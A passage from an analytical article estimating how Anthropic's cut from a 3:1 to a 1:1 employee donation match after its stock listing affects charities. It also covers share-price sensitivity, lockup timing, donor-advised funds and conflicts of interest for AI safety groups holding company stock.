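The participation rate of one half is well above the one fifth that Chen assumed in his estimate of future donations, and it suggests that the lower match still attracts people. Pollard put the workforce at 5,300, so about 2,650 people take part. Anthropic had far fewer employees than that in mid-2024, so most participants must have joined after the cut. If 800 current employees joined before the cut and all of them take part, then 1,850 of the 4,500 newer employees do too, or about 41%. That percentage is higher if some early employees don't take part.

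Participation doesn't measure the size of the gifts, though, because an employee who pledges 1% of a grant counts the same as one who pledges half. The old terms may have drawn in about as many people but led them to give much more.

### What the lower match cost charities

The news site TechCrunch estimated on the day of the listing that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock and that Anthropic would match it with about $53 billion, at a share price of $95. Canelakes reports both figures. Together they come to $76 billion, more than nine times what Coefficient Giving, a large funder of global health and AI safety work, has directed to charity since 2014. (TechCrunch's headline total of $156 billion also included the Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes as a wholly owned company with its own block of shares.)

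If Anthropic matches every pledged share at either 3:1 or 1:1, the two figures determine how much stock gets each ratio. Call the pledges with the old ratio *x* and those with the new ratio *y*, in billions of dollars:

*x* + *y* = 23

3*x* + *y* = 53

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2*x* = 30, so early employees have pledged about $15 billion (*x*) and later hires about $8 billion (*y*). Anthropic matches the early employees' pledges with $45 billion and the later hires' with $8 billion. At the old ratio, it would have matched the later hires' pledges with $24 billion, so the cut costs charities about $16 billion on pledges that employees have already made.

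Some later hires have probably pledged more than a quarter of their stock, and Anthropic doesn't match the excess. The $15 billion and $8 billion figures would then be wrong, but the $16 billion figure would still hold, because it doesn't depend on how the pledges divide. Matching all $23 billion at 3:1 would cost Anthropic $69 billion, which is $16 billion more than the estimated $53 billion. The calculation fails only if people have pledged more than half of their stock, because the old terms wouldn't have matched that excess either.

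Rounding has a large effect on the loss figure. If the pledges are between $22.5 billion and $23.5 billion, and the match is between $52.5 billion and $53.5 billion, the loss could be anything from $14 billion to $18 billion.

A more serious problem is that TechCrunch may have assumed the answer. Canelakes doesn't explain how TechCrunch got from $23 billion to $53 billion. If TechCrunch had the number of matching shares that Anthropic expects to issue, the calculation gives real information about who made the pledges. But if it guessed that early employees had made about 65% of the pledges and applied the two match ratios, the calculation only reproduces that guess, and the $16 billion is no more reliable than the 65%. A filing that listed pledged shares by match ratio would settle this.

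The loss also changes with the share price, because the pledges and the match are both in shares. This table converts TechCrunch's estimate into shares at $95 and revalues them at other prices from the first days of trading.

| Share price | Employee pledges | Anthropic's match | Match lost to the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (price in the offering) | $20.1 billion | $46.3 billion | $14.0 billion |
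| $87.64 (close on November 23) | $21.2 billion | $48.9 billion | $14.8 billion |
| $95.00 (TechCrunch's assumption) | $23.0 billion | $53.0 billion | $16.0 billion |
| $111.50 (first trade on November 19) | $27.0 billion | $62.2 billion | $18.8 billion |

The match comes to about 558 million shares. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in the offering, which at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, so the match equals roughly 3% of the company. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares in the offering. The match is more than half that number of shares, and Anthropic receives no money for them. If later hires had kept the old ratio, Anthropic would have owed about 168 million more shares, or nearly another 1% of the company. The 18 billion may already include some of this dilution, since it counts shares that people have a right to receive but don't yet own.

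Most of the accounting expense is probably still to come. The charges that Weinberg and Rijo reported total about $2.7 billion. Even if Anthropic valued the shares at only a quarter of the offering price, that would cover fewer than 130 million of the 558 million shares. If it records the remaining expense as it contributes the other shares, the charges in some future quarters could be much larger than $2.0 billion.

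### Why $16 billion isn't the whole effect

The calculation treats pledges as fixed, but how much people pledge depends partly on the match. A later hire with 100 shares might have pledged 50 under the old terms but stop at the new cap of 25. Charity would then get 50 shares, including the match, instead of 200, a loss of 150. The calculation would count only 50 of those lost shares, because it compares the old match of 75 with the new match of 25 on the 25 shares actually pledged.

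If every later hire had behaved like that, their $8 billion of pledges would have been $16 billion under the old terms, and Anthropic would have added $48 billion. Charities would have received $64 billion instead of $16 billion, so the loss would be $48 billion, three times the first estimate. This is an extreme case, because many people give less than a quarter of their stock and never come near the cap.

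Employees can also respond to the cut by pledging more. Someone who wants 40 shares to reach charity could pledge 10 under the old terms but must pledge 20 under the new ones. This method gives a loss of 40 matching shares, but charity still gets 40 shares because the employee gives 10 more.

So $16 billion is a reasonable first guess at the cost of the cut, but the true figure could be well above or below it. The cost will grow as later hires earn more of their shares and Anthropic keeps hiring.

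### When charities get the money

Charities will receive little of this money before the spring of 2027. Investment banks usually require insiders to accept a lockup, a period after a listing when they may not sell, so that heavy selling doesn't push the price down. Canelakes reports that the lockup for most holders of Anthropic stock lasts up to 180 days. It runs until May 17, 2027, counting from November 18, when Anthropic set the offering price, but could end sooner once the company has reported its first-quarter results. Many employees also can't give away most of their shares during the lockup, so they can't avoid the wait by donating stock for a charity to sell. The co-founders must wait longer, up to a year for part of their stock.

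After that, no law sets a deadline for grants. US private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, but donor-advised funds have no such rule. Donors take their tax deduction when the stock enters the fund, so they have no tax reason to recommend grants quickly. A donor could put in $10 million of stock in June 2027, receive $30 million in matching shares, and recommend no grants until 2035.

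Whether they will wait depends on temperament, and the people Pollard interviewed disagreed about it. Adam Nash, Daffy's chief executive, expects AI workers to give faster than earlier generations because they can see what the technology is already doing. Nash has a product to sell, but people who expect AI to change the world within a few years have an unusually strong reason to give soon. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, also expects this group to feel more urgency, but he noted that few technology executives have managed to give everything away. Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects, pointed out that spending charitable money well is hard. A donor who has never made a grant may need a year or two to find organizations that could use $40 million.

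Until the shares are sold, the value of the pledges and the match depends on Anthropic's share price. Together they come to about 800 million shares, so each $10 fall in the price removes $8 billion. The stock closed at $97.17 on its first day and at $87.64 two trading days later. Transformer had warned before the listing that a crash in AI stocks could wipe out much of the money, or that employees might buy yachts instead. Binding pledges should prevent employees from spending the stock they cover on themselves, but they don't protect against a crash. A donor-advised fund can reduce that risk by selling as soon as the lockup allows, if the donor and the fund agree to.

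### Safety groups with a stake in Anthropic

Some people already worried that nonprofits might go easy on an AI company whose staff fund them. Gifts of stock make the problem more direct. Suppose a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities owns $20 million of Anthropic shares and finds a serious flaw in Claude. If publishing the flaw would cut the share price by 5%, the group would lose $1 million. Even honest staff might then check the result one more time or soften the summary.

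A charity could sell the shares on the day it receives them. The listing makes this much easier, since a charity that received private stock in 2025 might have had no way to sell it. Most charities may never hold any shares, because donor-advised funds commonly sell what they receive and make grants in cash. Class N stock also carries no votes, so a charity that holds it gains no say over the company.

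Selling shares removes only part of the conflict of interest. A group that gets a cash grant in 2027 and hopes for another in 2028 still benefits if Anthropic's stock rises, because its donors' remaining pledges will be worth more. It also has a reason not to annoy those donors, who work at the company it is supposed to scrutinize. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, which addresses the conflict more thoroughly than a rule about selling shares but means turning down what may become the field's largest source of funds.

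The same difficulty affects organizations that make grants to safety groups. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, formed Coefficient Giving with his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Pollard, the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit from it personally. That removes their financial interest, but the nonprofit still has more to give away if Anthropic does well. Whether this affects grants to Anthropic's critics depends on who controls the nonprofit and what it funds. The couple have not publicly named it.
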